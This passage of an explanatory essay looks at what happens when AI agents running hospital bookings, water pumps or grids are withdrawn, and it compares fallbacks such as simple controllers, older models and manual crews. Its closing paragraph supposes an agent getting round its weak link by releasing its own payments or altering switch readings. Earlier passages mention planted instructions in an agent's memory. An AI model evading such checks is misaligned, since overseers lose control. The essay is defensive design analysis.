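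Security experts didn't think industrial companies had lost anything essential either. In BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026), they advise the people who protect factories and utilities that they don't need Mythos. One suggests using ordinary language models for tedious work such as writing reports.

In an earlier withdrawal, people had been relying on the AI for slightly longer. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, some four months after its launch. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that many people turned to tools to get around internet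 blocks.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, studied a larger sample of over 36,000 programmers and found a different result. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These findings are for ChatGPT in early 2023, which was a far weaker assistant than the agents of 2026.

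Withdrawing an agent does more harm the longer people have depended on it, because their fallback shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital receives 500 booking requests a day and once employed ten clerks who each handled 50. After two years of using an agent, it has only two clerks. If the agent disappears for 19 days, as Fable 5 nearly did, the original ten could have kept up, but the remaining two can handle only 100 requests a day, so the backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 7,600. If the agent then returns with enough capacity for 600 requests a day, and the clerks go back to other duties, clearing the backlog takes another 76 days.

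The US government gave its own departments much longer than it gave Anthropic's customers. In February 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Departments that relied on them, such as Defense, had six months to phase them out. A federal judge in California blocked the order in March while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. By late June the dispute had eased, though Axios reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable 5's return.

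Six months is a reasonable guess at how long a large organisation needs to stop using an AI system it has built into its work. That is enough time to test a replacement and move the work across in stages, and it is about 2,900 times as long as 90 minutes.

### Outages

Outages are more common than withdrawals and usually much shorter. They also test whether a fallback is independent of what it replaces. On 23 June, with Fable 5 still suspended, several of Anthropic's remaining models began returning errors. Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) shows that a fix was in place 34 minutes after the company began investigating. Customers who had moved from Fable 5 to an older Claude model still depended on Anthropic, so some of them lost their fallback as well.

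Changing suppliers does not always help either. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare said that a file its systems use to detect bots had grown beyond the permitted size, and the software that read it crashed. A business that kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude would have lost both for the same reason, much as a flame on the wrong side of a weapon could defeat safeguards that seemed separate.

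Even a low error rate can interrupt a long task. On 16 July 2026, requests to Fable 5 through Copilot failed at an average rate of 1.4 per cent over four and a half hours, peaking at 30.85 per cent, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). At the average rate, a single question would rarely have failed, but an agent making 100 requests to finish a job would have had a 76 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰), if the failures were independent. Most programs try again after an error, which usually works but can repeat an action, as Sah and colleagues found. GitHub's users could avoid the fault by choosing another model, but this required either someone watching or software that switched automatically.

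Another problem with agents that work unattended is that nobody may notice when they don't run. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that during an outage on 13 November 2026, some of Claude's scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late and others did not run at all. A late task may cause little trouble, but a skipped one can go unnoticed until somebody finds the result missing. When a separate fault hours later delayed customers' payments to Anthropic, the company applied them afterwards and told people not to pay again. Delaying work like this is safer than skipping it, because the work stays in a queue and nobody has to remember it.

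An agent can also be unable to do its job while its model is running perfectly, because it depends on other services. An agent that books appointments, for example, needs a working calendar. A fault at Microsoft on 12 and 13 November stopped Claude from reliably reaching customers' email and calendars for over 24 hours, and Anthropic could only wait for Microsoft to repair it.

### Whether people can take the work back

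Keeping staff on hand helps little if they can no longer do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened when experienced doctors who had begun using such a tool worked without it.

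They studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before with unassisted examinations in the three months after:

| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
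| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it reflects a loss of skill, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more of every thousand patients after using the tool for only a few months.

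The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. Doctors did 1,382 examinations after the tool arrived (the last two rows of the table combined), 74 per cent more than before, so they may have been more hurried or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The last row shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Their own skill may have declined so far that the tool could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without AI, then tested all of them without it, could separate these explanations.

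Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took the automation away in stages. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

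Someone who takes over from an agent will probably need that second kind of skill most. A clerk probably still knows how to book an appointment, but it is harder to work out which of several thousand appointments are wrong and which the agent was in the middle of changing.

Some future staff will never have learned to do the work themselves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students with no chatbot, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study covered only a few sessions of schoolwork, so it is weak evidence about a whole career, but it suggests people can keep much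 of their ability if designers make them do part of the work.

### What AI runs today

The harm from withdrawing an AI also depends on whether it was advising people or acting for them. People who lose an adviser still make decisions, though perhaps more slowly or less well, but when an AI that acts for them is withdrawn, its work stops until someone else takes over.

In most public infrastructure, AI based on language models still seems to be used mainly for advice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than methods for assuring its safety are maturing. Their main example is a realistic but hypothetical assistant at an electricity grid operator. It reads manuals, incident reports and notes on the network, then suggests what to inspect or which switch to operate, and an engineer decides.

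An assistant that only gives advice is effectively making the decisions if people routinely accept what it suggests. In the same scenario, an attacker has tampered with one of the assistant's sources, and a tired engineer accepts a plausible but unsafe suggestion because there is no time to check it. If people rely on an assistant this way and it is suddenly withdrawn, they will be short of practice as well as information.

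**Electricity and water** systems have run automatically for decades, mostly without AI. Protective relays disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and programmable controllers run pumps and chemical dosing at water plants. These devices follow fixed rules on local equipment and would keep working if every language model vanished. The more advanced uses of AI are mostly in higher-level work than direct control of equipment. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI tool that reads reports of equipment outages for its engineers.

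AI controls some industrial equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by DeepMind and Google, describes a system that takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and adjusts the cooling of Google's data centres. If operators switch it off, the cooling returns to conventional rules. The servers stay cool, but the electricity bill is higher. The switched-off system nearly passes all four tests of a safe state, but only because the older controls are still installed and working.

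**Finance** gives machines more freedom, although much of its automation is ordinary software like Knight Capital's. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55 per cent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The autonomous share has probably grown since then, because agents have become much more capable.

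**Health services** mostly use AI to help clinicians, as in colonoscopy, but have begun to let it act. In January 2026 Utah started a trial in which a system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions without a doctor deciding each time. If that service stopped, patients could still ask a doctor, and their grace period would last until their tablets ran out. Doctors could manage the extra requests from a few hundred patients, but not from a few million if they had long since stopped setting aside time for renewals.

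Shared suppliers make this worse. Thapa and colleagues warn that one fault in the chain of data, models and cloud services behind an AI system can affect otherwise unconnected organisations. They mainly discuss attacks, but a withdrawal spreads the same way. If a grid operator, a bank and a hospital all use one model, they lose it at the same time and compete for the same replacements.

### Switching off the data centres

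Cutting the power to the computers that run AI would affect the electricity grid. Grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and they have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station. The sudden loss of a very large customer causes the opposite problem by leaving the grid with too much power.

This happened in the eastern United States on 10 July 2024, although nobody meant to switch anything off. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). A device on a high-voltage line failed, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, causing six short voltage dips in 82 seconds.

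Data centres nearby protect their computers from such dips with batteries and generators. Some of their protection systems count disturbances, and after three within a minute they disconnect the data centre from the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. Enough data centres disconnected to remove about 1,500 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. The grid's frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and its voltage rose as much as 7 per cent above normal. Operators had to bring the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it.

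The grid coped, and the computers could keep working on backup power. But each data centre protected itself without regard to the others, much like the Waymo cars that stopped separately in the blackout. Data centres have grown considerably since 2024, so the same reaction could now remove much more demand at once.

An emergency order to halt AI by deliberately cutting power to many data centres could have a similar effect. Leaving the power on would not entirely prevent this, because AI chips draw far less electricity when idle, so demand would still fall sharply if they all stopped work at once. The remedy is to halt the work in stages, as a chemical plant does. Shedding 1,500 megawatts evenly over half an hour would lower demand by 50 megawatts a minute, giving power stations time to reduce their output. The 90 minutes that Anthropic had in June would probably be plenty for the grid operator,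 but a hospital could not hire and train eight booking clerks in that time.

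## Rules and fallback designs that try to supply a safe state

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to include a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". No other AI law names the condition a system should be in after it stops. But the Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Perez compared forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found no definition in the others either.

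The requirement does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, though a later one may define a safe state.

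Many agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that buys tomatoes is almost certainly not high-risk under the Act, and one that moves routine hospital appointments may not be either.

Where the rules do apply, the supplier builds the stop button and the customer's staff press it. But whether it is safe to stop depends on the surroundings, which the supplier may know little about. For example, a company that sells booking agents cannot tell whether a particular hospital has already closed its old system. The Act is also weak on backups, because Article 15 provides only that a system's robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans.

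Only seven of the forty documents contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system in operation. Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete. It requires developers and suppliers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and it lets the authorities demand a suspension or recall. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, so in a crisis several agencies might act, or none might. None of the laws sets the order in which an agent's parts should stop. Only China has a rule on what to preserve. Companies that halt a human-like chatbot service there over a major security threat must store the records.

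### Two American bills that count the cost of stopping

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, including any training under way and every derivative they controlled. Perez considers it the first proposal to address the harm that a shutdown can itself cause. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down.

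The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, shares this concern. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in Congress on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), lists measures that should match the severity and immediacy of the danger:

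- slowing the model down, or reducing its users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

The Secretary would have to weigh these measures against the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

A list like this is more useful than a single switch. A hospital agent slowed to a tenth of its normal speed would still finish moving the patient it was working on, though not the whole job by eight o'clock. But only the last measure provides for the work that has to continue, and a developer can supply only part of it. The developer can offer last year's model but can't keep a hospital's old booking system open or employ its clerks.

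Perez would therefore require the hospitals, banks and utilities themselves to sustain a minimum service during an interruption, enough, for example, to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. US continuity rules for health records, power grids and banks already cover emergency operation and recovery, but Perez finds none that requires an organisation to be able to work without AI.

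The bill also sets no time limit on a halt order and no conditions for resuming service. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Under that timetable, Anthropic could have had an answer about Fable 5 in roughly a week, whereas the restrictions lasted 18 days.

Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges in an article published by his office that the current version of his bill also would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot halt copies on other people's computers. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members take office in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

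Infrastructure operators also have voluntary guidance on adding AI to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and include AI failures in their emergency plans. They also recommend fail-safe mechanisms that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations, and warn against leaving safety decisions to language models.

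This is sensible advice, but an operator still has to design the mechanism. Thapa and colleagues find that existing frameworks offer operators little help with ageing equipment, services that can never pause, and models that an outside supplier controls.

### A simple controller in reserve

Control engineers were working on this problem long before language models existed. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which lets a machine use sophisticated software that nobody fully trusts. The machine has a complex controller and a simple one. The complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, but engineers can check the simple one thoroughly or even prove that it works. A switch monitors the machine and selects which controller is in charge.

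The switch must act while the simple controller can still rescue the machine. The acceptable conditions form a set, *S*. A condition is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the machine within *S* from then on. These conditions form the recoverable set, *R*, which is usually smaller than *S*. For example, a pole balanced on a moving cart may still be close enough to vertical to be within *S* but already be tipping too fast for the cart's motor to catch it.

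The switch checks the machine at short, regular intervals. It lets the complex controller continue only if nothing that controller could do before the next check would take the machine out of *R*. A machine that starts in *R* will therefore be in *R* at every check, so the simple controller can always take over in time, however badly the complex one behaves. Engineers still have to trust the simple controller, the switch and their model of the machine, but not the complex controller.

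For many machines they can describe part of *R* with a single inequality:

*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1

Here *x* lists how far the machine is from its target (the pole's tilt and speed, for example) and *P* is a table of weights. Engineers choose *P* so that every condition that satisfies the inequality is acceptable and the left-hand side keeps shrinking while the simple controller is running. A machine that starts inside this boundary therefore stays inside it. The switch can also be simple, because checking the inequality takes only a few multiplications.

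Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which pairs flight-control software designed for that aircraft with a secondary controller based on the older 747's. Some industrial AI has a similar safeguard. In a 35-day test announced in 2022, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant, while a separate safety system could still shut the equipment down.

The same reasoning applies to records. An acceptable condition for the hospital might be that every patient's appointment is in at least one system. The simple controller could be a short script that restores any missing appointment from the original entry. The hospital then stays in *R* as long as something other than the agent enforces the rule of checking each copy before deleting the original.

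Simplex therefore meets the third test by keeping the agent out of conditions from which the simple controller could not rescue the machine in time. This makes the agent less useful, because it can't take a shortcut that leaves *R* even briefly. The method also needs a reliable model of what the agent can affect. Engineers have such a model for a tank or a pole, but nobody has one for a contract negotiation, where it is unclear which conditions are recoverable or what a simple controller would say to the other side.

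### Twelve hours of water

In Simplex the fallback is already connected. Many organisations would instead have to send for a crew, so they need to know how long the crew has before the shutdown causes harm. Suppose an agent runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank. The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres of usable water and the town draws 500 an hour. If the agent stops the pumps when the tank is full, the town has 6,000 ÷ 500 = 12 hours of water. A crew that arrives 4 hours after the alarm and can start the pumps by hand has 8 hours to spare.

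That margin depends on circumstances the utility does not fully control:

| Situation when the pumps stop | Time until the tank is empty | Time left when the crew arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tank full, normal demand, immediate alarm | 12 hours | 8 hours |
| Tank full, demand doubled by a heatwave, immediate alarm | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Tank one-third full, normal demand, immediate alarm | 4 hours | None |
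| Tank full, normal demand, nobody notices for 9 hours | 12 hours | The crew is 1 hour late |

In general, the fallback works only if

time to notice + time to take over + time to take effect < time until harm

If the crew needs 4 hours and demand is normal, any level below 2,000 cubic metres is outside the recoverable set, even though the taps are still running. The utility could set an alarm at 3,000 cubic metres to allow two extra hours. It could also fit a float switch that starts the pumps at that level without a crew, provided the agent cannot override it.

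A fallback that is adequate for one of the agent's powers can be useless for another. If the agent stops the pumps, the water in the tank gives a crew time to arrive. But if the agent adds too much chlorine downstream of the tank, the overchlorinated water may reach customers long before the crew arrives.

A power grid allows far less time. When a power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Before anything else responds, it falls at a rate of approximately

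Δ*P* × *f*₀ / (2*HG*)

where Δ*P* is the lost power, *f*₀ is the normal frequency and *G* is the capacity of the running generators. *H* measures the energy stored in their rotation, in seconds of full output. Take an invented grid with 50,000 megawatts of generators, a normal frequency of 60 hertz and an *H* of 4 seconds. If an agent wrongly disconnects 2,000 megawatts, the frequency starts to fall by 0.3 hertz a second. If protective equipment begins cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, the operators have a little over two seconds.

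Two seconds is too short for a crew to help or for a backup model to start up. Grids survive such losses because other generators respond automatically. An agent that controlled power stations directly would need a fallback that was already running and connected.

Like a weapon's weak link, the fallback has to take effect in time. A weapon's designers can settle much of the timing at the factory by choosing materials, and the result holds for every weapon of that type. A utility, however, has to work out the timing for its own tank, crew and town, and do it again whenever it gives the agent new powers or dismisses staff.

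Here too, a single event can both cut off the agent and delay the crew. Suppose the crew arrives too late after one fault in 1,000 in ordinary weather. Suppose also that one fault in 50 happens during a storm that cuts the agent's connection and closes the road, and that the crew arrives too late for half of those faults. Storms alone then make the crew late after one fault in 100, about ten times the risk in ordinary weather, so the utility would gain more from keeping someone near the pumps during storms than from buying the crew a faster van.

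### An older model takes over

A float switch cannot take over work that needs language or judgement, such as answering a patient's email. The obvious fallback for that work is a weaker AI model that people trust more. A model is "trusted" if people do not expect it to work against them, either because it is too limited or because it has held up through enough testing and use. This trust rests on a judgement about evidence, which gives much weaker assurance than a proof about a float switch.

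The operator has to prepare before the newer model fails. It picks an older model, tests it on the actual job and adapts the instructions, since wording that suits one model may work badly with another. It reserves enough computing capacity to run the older model at full load. It then decides what will trigger the switch, such as a warning from the developer or a surge in corrections by staff, and names someone who can order it. When the trigger occurs, the operator sends new requests to the older model and gives it fewer powers than the newer one had.

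The older model should not simply inherit the newer agent's memory. If that memory contains mistakes, or instructions that an attacker planted, the older model may repeat the mistakes or follow the instructions. It may even be easier to fool than the newer agent. Starting the older model from records that the newer agent could not alter is safer, though it loses some context.

Suppose the newer model fails on one job in 1,000 and the older one on one job in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one job in 100,000. If the older model also fails on a fifth of the jobs where the newer one fails, both fail on one job in 5,000, twenty times as often. Two models from one company are more likely to fail together, as several did in Anthropic's June outage, and even a different supplier may rent servers from the same cloud provider.

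### People who have practised

Manual operation is less likely to share the agent's fault, but the manual procedure may be the least tested part of an organisation's plan. A usable procedure specifies who has the authority to take over, when they should do so, and how quickly the service must be stable again. The organisation can then test the procedure by switching the agent off on a quiet day and timing how long staff take to stabilise the service. These drills also give staff practice in skills they would otherwise lose.

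Most organisations would learn a great deal from their first drill, but even a long run of successful drills is limited evidence of reliability. If a utility holds 20 drills and the crew succeeds every time, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent, since 0.86²⁰ is roughly 0.05. At one drill a month, that takes 20 months. The crew will also perform worse on a stormy night than in drills held on quiet days.

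Staff need information as well as skill. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where the agent cannot change them, and test whether they can restore the records from those copies. A hospital could print the next day's appointments every evening. If the agent failed overnight, the hospital's clinic could still open at eight using the printed list, though it might be slightly out of date.

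For physical equipment, Perez also wants suppliers to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training. Such a control helps only with hazards that people nearby can see and interrupt. In a chemical plant, the control would have to start the shutdown sequence instead of cutting the power.

### Narrower powers and slower actions

Making an agent fail safely is easier if it can't do much damage before the fallback takes effect. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose operator deliberately limits its authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread. The agent gets only the permissions its job needs, reaches its tools through an intermediary and asks a person to approve certain steps.

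Limits of this kind also give people more time to respond. Suppose the water utility's pumps have a built-in minimum combined flow of 300 cubic metres an hour, so the agent can slow them but not stop them. At normal demand the tank then loses at most 200 cubic metres an hour and lasts 30 hours instead of 12. The utility gives up some savings because it sometimes has to pump when electricity is expensive. The limit must be in the pumps' own controls, because an agent instructed never to go below 300 might misread or ignore the instruction.

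Perez's proposal to "defer finality" also provides time. For specified actions, the law would require an interval between the agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a database would keep deleted records recoverable, and a message would go out after a delay. The grower's noon deadline happened to give the sauce company a similar interval.

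Holding an action for a set interval is useful only if somebody reviews it before the hold ends. Holding a payment for an hour at three in the morning does nothing if the accounts staff start at nine. The designer also has to choose what happens when nobody responds. If the payment goes through, an unattended hold offers no protection, and if it lapses, one absent employee can stop the company paying its suppliers. Lapsing is probably better for large or unusual payments, and going through for small routine ones. In either case, the agent must not be able to approve its own request.

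Perez would limit such delays to actions harmful enough to justify them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. An agent that orders an urgent drug for a patient should not have to wait an hour. The method also would not have suited Knight Capital, whose business depended on trading immediately.

### Losing functions in order

None of these substitutes excludes the others, and a careful operator can arrange them as steps down from full service. For the water utility, the steps might look like this:

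| Step | Who or what runs the pumps | What the utility gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent, within built-in limits | Some of the possible savings on electricity |
| 2 | The agent proposes and a person approves | Speed, and the person's time |
| 3 | An older model proposes and a person approves | More of the savings |
| 4 | Float switches | Any planning for prices or weather |
| 5 | A crew working by hand | Other repairs, which have to wait |
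| 6 | Nobody, while the tank drains | Everything except the remaining hours of water |

This is graceful degradation. The system loses cheap electricity first and keeps the town's water supply, its most important function, through the last step. It works only if each step can run without the ones above it. If the float switches send their readings through the agent's server, step 4 fails along with step 1.

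The utility should sometimes skip steps. If the agent is only making odd choices, requiring a person's approval may be enough. If an intruder controls the network, the utility should go straight to the float switches, because trying steps 2 and 3 first would waste hours' worth of water. The Kill Switch Act would leave a similar choice among its listed measures to the Secretary, who would know less about any particular tank than the utility does.

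Work that people do for each other needs a different kind of ordering. The invented hospital that kept two of its ten booking clerks can handle 100 of its 500 daily requests by hand. If no more than 100 are urgent, the clerks can handle all of those while the rest wait, which would be a defensible minimum service for a few days. But someone has to pick out the urgent requests, and if the agent used to do that, the clerks may have to read all 500 before they can book any.

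Restoring an agent to service also needs a plan. Perez found no law that settles who may authorise an AI system's return to service, or on what evidence. A cautious operator would have the repaired agent make suggestions for a while as people kept running the service, and would return its powers one at a time. This takes longer than restoring them all at once, and managers who are losing money each day will be tempted to skip it.

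### How the substitutes score

The table applies the four tests to each substitute, assuming that the operator has set it up competently.

| Substitute | Harmless? | Stays so without control? | In time from any condition? | Independent of the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | Mostly; the service continues at lower quality | While its power and sensors last | Yes, if the switch keeps the agent in the recoverable set | Yes |
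| Older model | Usually, but it can make its own mistakes | No | Only if it is on standby and the harm is slow | Only with separate records and credentials |
| Manual operation | Yes, with practised staff | No, people are the control | Only where there are minutes or hours to spare | Yes, if staff have their own information |
| Limited authority | Less harmful, within the limits | Yes, if the limits are built in | Already in force | Yes, if something else enforces the limits |
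| Delayed actions | Yes, unless waiting does harm | Until the delay ends | For the actions it covers | Yes, if the agent cannot release them |

Their costs and weak points differ as well:

| Substitute | Main cost | Chance of sharing the agent's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | Engineering work, and a more restricted agent | Low, except through common sensors or power |
| Older model | Spare computing capacity and regular tests | High with the same supplier, moderate with another |
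| Manual operation | Wages and practice time | Low, but storms and false readings affect both |
| Limited authority | Useful things the agent may no longer do | Low, unless the agent can change its own permissions |
| Delayed actions | Slower business, and people to review | Moderate if reviewers rely on the agent's own account |

Simple controllers and built-in limits are the best of these designs, and both take effect before anything goes wrong, but they suit the jobs that least need a language model. The older model can take over the widest range of work, but it has the weakest claim to be a safe state because it is another agent that someone has to watch. For a hospital's bookings, the best available design probably combines limits on what the agent can delete, an older model for routine requests, and enough clerks for the urgent ones.

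### Do nuclear safety principles carry over?

Several writers have urged AI developers to learn from nuclear engineers. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) introduce their case for layered defences with the Goldsboro accident. By their count, three of a bomb's four safety mechanisms failed and the last one held. They say that modern nuclear weapons, reactors and aviation use layers of protection because failure can do serious harm, the systems are complex and nobody can predict every threat. They think the same three reasons apply to advanced AI.

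Adding layers of protection is not enough by itself. More switches of the kind that closed during the Goldsboro fall would have added little, and Sandia's later designs relied instead on components failing in a known order. A company that has four language models check one another's work has four layers, but it may not know which will fail first or whether one misleading document would make all four fail.

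Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, borrow more widely. They draw on a catalogue of over 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields, including fail-safe design and sacrificial parts that absorb damage. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by its consequences and adds up the results:

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

This requires a list of possible accidents, which nobody has for a system built on a language model. Gutfraind and Bier therefore prefer strategies that work without one. Donnell gave weapon designers similar advice, and that similarity is probably the best reason to expect some of nuclear engineering to apply to AI agents.

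The evidence that it does is thin. In the one trial Gutfraind and Bier cite, reviewers considered the whole catalogue of strategies for a system that sometimes made up its answers. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent. Gutfraind and Bier's example of fail-safe design is software that responds to an anomaly by going into a safe state "such as human intervention". That works only if someone is free to intervene, but during San Francisco's blackout Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its staff could respond.

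*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the fields differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson.

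Most of these objections concern treaties, inspections and arms races, and have little bearing on whether a fallback will work. But the breadth of AI's uses does matter to an engineer. A weak link in a nuclear weapon has to remove only one function. An agent that books appointments, orders drugs and answers complaints can do harm through each of those jobs, and disabling a part to make one job safe may stop another.

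Unlike a fire, an agent may also look for a way round the weak link. Gutfraind and Bier recognise this, and recommend that designers treat a capable model as a possible adversary and use strategies against it from fields such as counter-terrorism. A weak link's melting point stays the same, but a company has to test its fallback again each time it deploys a more capable agent, because the new agent may find a way to release its own payments or change the readings that the switch relies on.
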